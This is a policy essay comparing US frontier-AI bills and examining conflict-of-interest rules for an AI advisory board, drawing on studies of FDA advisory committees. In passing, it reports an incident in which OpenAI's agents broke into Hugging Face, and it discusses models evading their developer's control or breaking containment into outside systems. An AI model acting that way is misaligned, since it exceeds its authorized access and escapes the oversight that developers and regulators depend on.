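On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other department could do so. Outside evaluators, registered with Commerce, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws.

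Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that Anthropic's bill would not let the government act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collected mostly hostile reactions from AI policy specialists. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had earlier proposed regulating companies rather than models, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns.

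Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, made the most specific criticism. Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to Commerce's finding. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thought this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law, particularly since the bill appears to take the same power from state courts.

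Anthropic had reason to be wary of giving officials more power. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Bullock noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will. Requiring officials to persuade a judge protects Anthropic's revenue, but it would also protect any other company a president disliked.

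Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and the harm figures came directly from California law. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when there is an urgent danger in a workplace. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and promised to give states more room, including over whether a developer can shut down its own models.

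Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are a poor comparison because losing control of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to suspend a model before arguing the case. He also said the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was serious misbehavior that fell far short of the harm figures. The attack is a good argument against using those figures to decide when the government may step in. It is a weaker argument about reporting, since Cimino said the draft requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

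The draft also seems inconsistent with the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework said Congress should override state law only if the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures it proposed. It suggested several ways of blocking a model, including restrictions an agency could impose itself, and called for exploring licences for evaluators. The draft requires a lawsuit to block a model and, according to Bullock, doesn't license evaluators. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act on frontier models, argued that by Anthropic's own standard the draft shouldn't override state law.

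The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, lets the commerce secretary suspend a model before going to court, and it covers chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Violating an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the same summary describes these orders as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the House bill also concentrates this power in Commerce.

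Anthropic's framework would also require evaluators at more companies. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and it covers developers above that threshold that have either high AI revenue or an AI research budget of more than $1 billion a year. The House bill requires an IVO, a licensed private assessor, only for very large developers, which must have both high revenue and high spending. Anthropic's requirement would therefore apply to a company that spends $2 billion a year and earns little, while the House bill's would not. Bullock also preferred the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement that developers employ evaluators continuously.

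### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), released on 2 June, asks Congress to build a national law on the state laws of California, New York and Illinois, and then to override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". By July, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was already presenting it as a success, writing in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states were moving towards a common baseline.

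The blueprint would also make CAISSI, then called CAISI, a permanent institution. Once it had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISSI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a model. If CAISSI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

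SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI's policy blueprint would give civilian scientists a job that the White House had just assigned to the National Security Agency. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) was fairly favorable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He welcomed the blueprint's statement that AI was starting to accelerate AI development, although he thought it understated the problem.

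In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line. She found that it did not define "severe risk", although its evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depended on the term. The deadline rule also means that the evaluation binds developers least when CAISSI is busiest. For example, if CAISSI can test two models a month and developers submit five, three could be released untested. Khan suggested a limited extension of the deadline instead. She accepted that there is a respectable reason not to put one government censor between a company and its customers.

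She was most concerned about the measurements. Under the blueprint, CAISSI would work out with developers how to measure "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), meaning AI speeding up the development of better AI, using data that the developers supply. Congress could write a neutral law and still leave companies to decide, through the test, what it covers. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous", she wrote. She proposed that the agency take industry's advice but publish its methods, have independent scientists check them and keep the final say. She also questioned the need for private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could do the work themselves.

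| | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a model | A judge, if Commerce asks | Not CAISSI; no other body named | Commerce secretary, with court review later |
| Danger required | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three causes | No stopping power; "severe risk" undefined | The same figures, from a longer list of causes |
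| Who assesses models | Registered private evaluators | CAISSI and private assessors it certifies | Licensed private assessors |
| State laws on the same risks | Overrides some | Overrides them | Bars new obligations |

### Capture or ordinary lobbying

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires an industry to steer regulation away from the public interest, deliberately and more than once. Neither proposal meets that definition so far, because neither has become law. Anthropic did intend to influence Congress. Mother Jones reported that it spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But specialists who share its concern about catastrophe disagree about whether the draft would make people safer, so it is hard to show that it works against the public interest.

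The Senate talks give more cause for concern. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, according to congressional sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relayed a Punchbowl News report that the senators were close to an agreement when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. If so, a company that the bill would regulate held it up over the power to stop its models.

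Even this may not be capture. The sources were anonymous, and the president had suggested he wouldn't sign a bill anyway. Anthropic also reportedly pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks, which would add to its own duties. The case for capture would be much stronger if senators dropped the injunction power at Anthropic's request, couldn't give a public reason, and did something similar in the next bill.

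In 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* published the paper in 2023. The draft AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. This matched OpenAI's position on what counts as dangerous, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made. The final Act put separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which a captured legislature probably wouldn't have done.

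### What researchers have counted

Most research on influence over AI policy records who took part or what experts believe, which is easier than showing that somebody changed a rule. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They coded the interviews for the channels that the experts described:

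| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Status and shared culture | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly feared that industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. With 17 interviews, the difference between a channel mentioned by 15 experts and one mentioned by 13 means little, and the counts measure how often experts think of a channel, not how often companies succeed with it. Still, agenda-setting and information management would both have most of their effect before a board voted on anything.

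A newer approach uses software to look for wording that bills share with model bills, as the American Civil Liberties Union did in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026). One of the model bills came from Workday, which sells personnel software, and another from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The study found that a 2024 Senate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, was very similar to the Lawyers' Committee's text. So civil-rights groups write legislation too, and readers can't tell from matching language whose interests it serves. But with such software, a senator's staff could quickly find out where a definition came from.

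The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The group opposes corporate lobbying, but a membership count is easy to check. The count doesn't show how members voted or who wrote the drafts, and some companies on the committee buy AI rather than sell it.

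The EU also involved nearly 1,000 participants in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model developers got their own workshops with the experts leading the work, while most other participants had far less access. Counting participants would not reveal such a difference. However, Meta refused to sign the finished code, so the workshops evidently didn't get every developer what it wanted.

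### Ties that are specific to AI experts

A drug specialist's financial ties to industry are often consulting fees or publicly traded shares. AI experts may hold shares in private companies, because many of the leading laboratories have been private for most of their existence and pay staff partly in shares. A former employee who owns a thousandth of one percent of a company worth $500 billion has a $5 million stake, and may be unable to sell it until the company arranges a sale. If they joined an advisory board before then, they would still have a conflict of interest, even if they opposed their former employer on every vote.

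Shares can also come with conditions. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce these terms and released former staff from them.

Researchers also need access to models and computing power, and developers often give it to them free. Free computing credits may be worth only a few thousand dollars, but losing access to unreleased models could end an evaluator's main line of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication. Readers can discount the report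 because METR disclosed this, but an expert who advised a board privately under similar terms might not be allowed to mention them.

University researchers aren't necessarily more independent. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Some of those grants probably had no effect on the recipients' views. But a board that excluded everyone who had ever accepted one would lose much of the field, and many of the remaining researchers would have grants from philanthropies that hold their own opinions.

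### The accusation that large companies want to burden rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. Amodei had made such accusations easier to make by acknowledging in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) that Anthropic helped pass the California, New York and Illinois laws.

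Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. This is a good answer for ordinary start-ups, but it doesn't address companies about to become large, which are the most likely to threaten Anthropic. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Their effect would depend on how burdensome they were. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 2% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion on research, which is annoying but unlikely to keep it out. If the company had to wait six months for an overworked evaluator, the delay could cost it far more.

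Many critics of the Anthropic draft worried about the opposite, that a large company wanted rules too weak to burden anyone, including itself. Both worries could be justified for different clauses. A reporting duty might cost a newcomer more than an incumbent, while a narrow power to block models would help both. Even a rule that raises rivals' costs may be worth having if those rivals had been skipping safety tests. It is more useful to ask what danger each clause reduces and whether a cheaper rule would reduce it as much.

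### The dispute over safety philanthropy

The most criticized philanthropy is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that it funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The philanthropy also gave more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organization that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, where the threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared.

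Some critics think this money has made policymakers worry about speculative catastrophes at the expense of discrimination, fraud and surveillance. Others think it has produced a lobby for slowing AI down. Both criticisms concern what the definition covers. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes a model that evades its developer's control but leaves out most fraud.

Defenders reply that a foundation doesn't sell AI and gains nothing when a rule passes. RAND has advised the government since the 1940s, and fellows work for the office that hosts them. Companies also have far more money for politics. Meta alone put $65 million into the 2026 midterms before taking back $25 million, according to a report Mowshowitz quoted. Groups that worry about catastrophe don't reliably support what the AI laboratories want. Calvin's organization sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic also supported, and a year later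 he said parts of the company's draft had made him "viscerally angry".

These are good replies to the charge of corruption, but they don't answer the concern about shared outlook. Calvin, Bullock and Anthropic disagree about who should be able to stop a model, but they all start from catastrophic risk. A board drawn from these circles could argue vigorously about how many deaths the definition should require and never discuss whether it should cover fraud. Khan made a similar point about OpenAI. She called its focus on catastrophe defensible but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from developers to the government. The harms this focus leaves out, such as fraud and discrimination, are the subject of most AI regulation and a continuing expense for companies that sell AI products.

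Accusations about funding can themselves pressure critics. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode and to Calvin personally, asking among other things about his communications on SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Routine public disclosure of grants would have provided most of the funding information OpenAI could legitimately seek, without a subpoena.

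Company money and philanthropic money may also become harder to tell apart. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company's shares. If some of that goes to AI safety groups, an expert's funding could depend on the company's share price even if the expert has never worked there or owned shares. A disclosure form that covers only employers and investments would not reveal this.

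## Screening conflicts of interest: the record of drug advisory committees

Conflict-of-interest rules for an AI board can start from existing federal law, under which agencies already screen their outside advisers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done much of this screening in public, so researchers could compare thousands of votes with the advisers' financial ties. Most of those votes concerned a single company's drug, though. A vote on what counts as a frontier model affects every developer at once, and the law is more lenient about votes of that kind.

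### The screening procedure

An agency first decides in what capacity an expert will serve. A special government employee works for no more than 130 days a year and gives the government their own judgment. A representative member speaks for an interest group, such as an industry or a union. The main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, covers special government employees but not representatives, because representatives aren't expected to be neutral about their group's interests. This makes the representative label easy to misuse. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted them for their expertise, and so hadn't checked these members for conflicts.

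Senator Warner's bill leaves some room for a commerce secretary to appoint company employees as representatives. It calls for "leading technical experts" and gives members a "fiduciary responsibility to the Board", which fits special government employees. But it also describes the groups they come from as "stakeholder" categories, and a secretary could cite that word to justify appointing representatives. Adding a sentence that specifies members' status would resolve the ambiguity.

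*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) describes the financial disclosure form that FDA advisers filled in before each meeting. The form covered investments, employment, patents, contracts and grants, as well as consulting and paid speaking in the previous 12 months.

An official compares the answers with section 208. That section of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it an offense for an employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The expert's interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, an organization the expert helps to run, and anyone with whom the expert is negotiating a job. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) says the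 matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

When an expert has a conflict, the expert can step aside from the matter, or the agency can leave them off the committee or grant a waiver. The official who appointed the expert may grant a waiver after finding that the interest is too small to affect their service. For a committee member, the official may instead certify that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict, so the agency can acknowledge a serious conflict and still keep the expert. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*, this second kind of waiver should describe the interest, the matter and any limits on what the member may do. The public can ask for a copy.

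### Votes that affect a whole industry

Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", which the ethics regulations define as one focused on specific people or a discrete and identifiable class of people. In the regulations' examples, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter, but a change in how taxpayers calculate depreciation is not. A definition of a frontier model resembles the truck standards, since only a few companies build such models.

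A particular matter may involve named parties, such as a company applying to sell a drug, or it may apply generally to a class. According to training material from the Department of Health and Human Services, an exemption for general matters lets committee members who are special government employees take part even if the matter affects their outside employer. The exemption doesn't apply if the matter has a "special or distinct effect" on the member or the employer beyond its effect on the class. It covers interests that come from a job, including a job the member hopes to get, but not shares in the employer. Another exemption allows up to $25,000 of publicly traded shares in an affected company when the matter is general.

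If the same rule applied to AI, a retired professor with $10,000 of shares in a privately held laboratory would probably need a waiver to vote on the definition, while an engineer who earns $600,000 a year at a frontier laboratory and owns no shares in it probably would not. In practice, many of the engineers hold shares, so the rule would apply to them too.

Because so few companies build frontier models, the definition of a "special or distinct effect" would matter a lot. Suppose five companies have models that score 30%, 45%, 62%, 81% and 88% on a set of hacking exercises. A vote on whether to use the exercises at all affects all five companies. A vote on whether to set the threshold at 60% or 65% changes the duties of only the company whose model scores 62%, so its employee should step aside. It is less clear whether employees of the two highest-scoring companies should too, since those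 companies would be happy for a rival to face the same costs. An ethics officer could make these decisions easier by listing, before each vote, which known models each option would cover.

Warner's bill bars members from deliberations and votes from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit". This test is hard to apply before a vote. If a strict definition would cost a member's employer $20 million a year, the employer benefits if the proposal fails and loses if it passes, and nobody knows which will happen until the members have voted. Section 208 avoids this problem because it covers any financial interest, whether the expert stands to gain or lose.

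The word "directly" is nearly as awkward. A definition imposes no costs until another part of the law attaches duties to it, so a company's lawyer could argue that almost any gain from it is indirect. The rule would then rarely apply to the Board's most important vote.

| Member | Section 208, on an industry-wide definition | Warner bill's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's employee without shares | May vote | May vote if the benefit is indirect |
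| Former employee with private shares | Needs a waiver | May vote if the benefit is indirect or small |
| Expert whose spouse holds private shares | Needs a waiver | Not clearly covered |
| Expert negotiating a job with a developer | May vote | Not clearly covered |
| Company employee appointed as a representative | Not covered | Same rule as for other members |

In some respects the bill is stricter than section 208. Members must report even the appearance of a conflict, and anyone who breaks the policy loses their seat. But the Board enforces the policy itself, and the bill doesn't mention waivers for experts whom the Board can't replace. The provisions on the Board don't exempt anyone from section 208, so members who are special government employees would have to satisfy both rules.

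### How FDA committees work

The FDA's drug advisory committees consist mostly of academic doctors and scientists, with a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. FDA staff choose the questions and can add voting experts for a particular meeting. The company presents its evidence, members of the public may speak, and the committee discusses the drug and usually votes.

The FDA makes its own decision after a committee votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's later action matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. Some of this agreement must reflect the committees' influence, but the FDA may also have leaned the same way before it called the meeting. When the two disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more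 lenient. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 drugs that committees had voted against, in many cases years later, when new evidence may have been available.

In the early 2000s, the FDA automatically excluded advisers who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company, but it could grant waivers for smaller interests. Congress tightened these rules in 2007, requiring the FDA to examine candidates' finances before appointing them, so that fewer would need waivers later, and generally to disclose waivers at least 15 days before a meeting. The U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest* also capped the rate of waivers, lowering the cap every year until it reached 75% of the starting rate in 2012. If 20% of advisers had waivers at the start, for example, no more than 15% could have them by 2012.

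Congress removed the cap in 2012. Pink Sheet's *Conflict Of Interest Rules Get Clean Sweep* (2012) reported that the House draft did so in one sentence. The FDA must still disclose waivers, and it must review its guidance on conflicts at least every five years to make sure it can get the scientific expertise it needs. Within five years, Congress had decided first that the FDA was too willing to accept conflicts and then that a fixed limit on them was a mistake.

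### Whether financial ties predict votes

Lurie, who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, and his colleagues studied all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a financial conflict. Only about 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal.

Lurie and colleagues examined whether committee members' ties to companies were associated with their votes, using one yes-or-no question about a drug from each of 76 meetings. They compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, so that differences between drugs wouldn't distort the result. Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60 in 100 members without ties supported a drug, about 66 in 100 members with ties would support it.

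Strangely, the effect came from ties to competitors, which were associated with a ratio of 1.20. The ratio for ties to the drug's own maker was 0.74, but only 11 meetings were suitable for testing this, and the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the true effect could have been large in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie may be a sign of a friendlier attitude to industry in general. They had to rely on what members declared because the FDA refused to release the disclosure forms.

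*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company behind the drug, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members with no ties (p = 0.03). For those who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high as for members with no ties. Members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors didn't vote significantly differently from members with no ties.

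*Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The New York Times, 2014) puts the probability that a member voted for the sponsor at 52% overall, 63% for members with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those who also sat on the sponsor's advisory board and no competitor's. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016) also links more favorable votes to owning shares in the sponsor alone or giving paid talks for it alone. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors voted less favorably than members with no ties.

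These figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind. A company picks advisers who already think well of its research, and they might have voted for its drug without being paid. But an agency choosing a committee doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because in both cases a panel full of the sponsor's advisers would be more favorable to the drug than other experts in the field.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analyzed 5,719 votes and found a smaller effect. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time, against 62.6% for those without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on the institute's board of overseers, while Lurie's employer had campaigned for stricter rules, and each study came out roughly as its backer might have liked. But the two results may be compatible,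 because an average over all ties can hide a stronger effect from ties to the drug's sponsor alone. In the Searle data, 89% of conflicts from 2002 on involved a competitor and only about a quarter involved the sponsor.

These studies provide little evidence about company employees, because the FDA doesn't let a sponsor's employees vote on its drug. Warner's Board would have voting members who work for the companies its definition covers. A salaried employee has a closer tie to a company than a professor who attends a few of its advisory meetings a year, so the 84% figure is probably a better guide to employees than the 63% figure.

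There is also little research on ties that pass through a nonprofit. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined who funded the advocacy groups in which the FDA committees' patient and consumer representatives were active. (Kanter is the Pham-Kanter of the 2014 study.) At 38% of the 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding, and at 11% the money came from the sponsor itself. The study didn't test whether these ties affected votes.

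The FDA generally treats such a tie as a problem of appearance rather than a conflict under section 208. It can let the person take part under a separate authorization, but it has never posted these authorizations. Section 208 would probably also not cover an AI expert whose nonprofit depends on a donor with a large stake in Anthropic. Warner's rule on appearances might cover this if the Board's disclosure form asked who funds a member's employer. The FDA's form puts appearance issues under "Other Involvements", in a space that takes up about 2% of the form.

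### Whether removing members would change the result

Removing conflicted members would rarely have changed a committee's recommendation. Lurie and colleagues found that removing them would have made the vote less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8, but wouldn't have reversed the majority at any of them. In the Searle Civil Justice Institute's sample of 416 drugs, five results would have changed, four of them to or from a tie.

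Pham-Kanter found that about 13% of participants at a typical meeting had a conflict, or between one and two people on a committee of 12. If each is 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the expected shift is about a sixth of a vote, which matters only when the committee is almost evenly split. If the advisory-board figure of 32 percentage points applied to four of 13 members, the expected shift would be about 1.3 votes. An AI board with four company employees would therefore be at greater risk of a biased vote than the average drug committee, even without counting those employees' influence on the discussion.

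The exceptions tend to come from close votes or committees with many conflicts. In 2021, the FDA's cancer committee reviewed six uses of three immunotherapy drugs that were already on the market. Members with waivers voted to keep a use more than three-quarters of the time, compared with about two-thirds for other members. One of the six results would have been different without the members with waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

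### The painkiller panel of 2005

Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex belong to a class of painkillers that companies sold as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Critics then faulted the FDA for giving conflict-of-interest waivers to four of the six members of the committee that recommended Vioxx in 1999.

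In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers from two committees whether each drug belonged on the market. They supported all three. A week later, *New York Times* reporters revealed that ten of the 32 had consulted for companies that made the drugs. The votes, in favor first, were:

| Drug | All 32 advisers | 10 with ties | 22 without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, 2 abstaining | 9–1 | 8–12, 2 abstaining |
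| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten advisers who had ties to drug makers, the panel would have recommended against Bextra and Vioxx. Those ten cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If ties had been unrelated to the Vioxx vote, the probability of finding at least nine of the ten among its 17 supporters would have been less than 1%. But drug makers hire doctors who treat arthritis, and these doctors see how much the pills help, so some of the gap may reflect the advisers' clinical experience.

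In April 2005 the FDA went against the panel on Bextra and asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug, partly because of rare but serious skin reactions. It kept Celebrex on the market with a stronger warning, and Merck never brought Vioxx back. The final result was therefore closer to the votes of the 22 advisers without ties.

The FDA had classified this as a general meeting, and its rules on detailed disclosure covered only meetings about specific products. At general meetings from 2001 to 2004, 34% of voting participants' appearances involved a declared conflict, compared with 23% at product meetings. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts disclosed at general meetings, compared with 14% at product meetings. Lurie and colleagues left general meetings out of their analysis of votes, so there is the least evidence about the kind of meeting an AI board would hold to write a definition.

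### The aducanumab panel of 2020

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes deposits of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials of it in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, a high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but still showed no benefit in the other.

The FDA took the drug to its nervous-system committee in November 2020. Agency staff had worked closely with Biogen, and the two wrote a joint briefing document that favored the drug, although the FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed. The FDA's last question to the committee was whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

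The FDA approved aducanumab the following June anyway. It used accelerated approval, reasoning that a drug that cleared amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, an argument it hadn't asked the committee to vote on. Three members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who later co-wrote Daval's study. A congressional investigation criticized the FDA's dealings with Biogen, Medicare largely restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

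Better screening of the committee wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the advisers were skeptical and it was the agency that had the close relationship with the company. Screening did keep out one of the drug's leading critics, the neurologist David Knopman, a committee member who had to miss the meeting because he had worked on Biogen's trials. He was later one of the three who resigned. Excluding former collaborators on the assumption that they will favor a company would also wrongly exclude an engineer who left an AI laboratory because its safety tests alarmed them.

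Overruling a committee so openly is unusual. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reported on a study that found six approvals in six years that followed negative votes. But an agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not consulting the committee.

### Fewer meetings and hand-picked panels

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings take a lot of preparation, and the pandemic may have contributed to the decline, but the decline started well before the pandemic.

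In the Harvard Gazette article *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (December 2025), one researcher said that under the current administration "pretty much all the meetings have been canceled". The researcher said the FDA had instead assembled ad hoc panels whose members had "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest" on some of the administration's favorite topics. An agency may have good reasons to assemble a special panel for a new question, but a panel outside the usual process may also avoid its checks.

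Section 208 doesn't cover "intellectual bias", which the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats as a separate concern from financial conflicts. A commerce secretary could fill an AI board entirely with people who have publicly called catastrophic risk a myth, or entirely with people who expect AI to kill everyone. If none of them owned shares, their financial disclosure forms would show nothing wrong. The main legal protection against this is the Federal Advisory Committee Act's loose requirement of balance.

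Intellectual bias is also hard to regulate, because experts are supposed to form opinions about their subject. Excluding everyone who has taken a position on AI risk would leave people who haven't thought about it. Publishing candidates' past statements on AI risk before the secretary appoints them would be more practical, because outsiders could see whether the candidates are all on one side.

### What strict exclusion costs

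People who want looser rules argue that the best experts are the ones companies hire, and some evidence supports this. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, compared FDA advisers' publications, grants and industry ties. Advisers with ties generally published more and won more government research grants. A statistical model of their votes linked ties both to greater skill and to a higher chance of supporting a drug. In the model, removing the ties would have had only a small effect on how they voted.

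Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can leave a panel without expertise it needs. In 2005, an FDA panel reviewed muraglitazar, a diabetes drug with possible effects on the heart, without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. The panel backed the drug. Within weeks, outside researchers published an analysis that found roughly twice as many deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it, and its developers later abandoned it. A cardiologist might have noticed the problem before the vote, though the FDA could have invited a different one from the thousands in the United States.

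The evidence from vacancy rates is less conclusive. Up to 24% of FDA advisory seats were vacant in fiscal year 2012, the last year under the cap on waivers. A year later the figure was 14%, a record low, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*. The drop fits the argument that the cap kept experts out. But vacancies stayed high on the drug committees, where complaints about lost expertise had been strongest, so the cap can't have been the only cause.

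Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of the 16 committees they studied had conflict rates of 20% or less, even though the others worked under the same rules. This suggests that an agency can often find suitable people without conflicts if it looks hard enough. Finding them would be harder for AI. A board could find plenty of independent computer scientists and virologists, but few people outside the AI laboratories have trained a frontier model.

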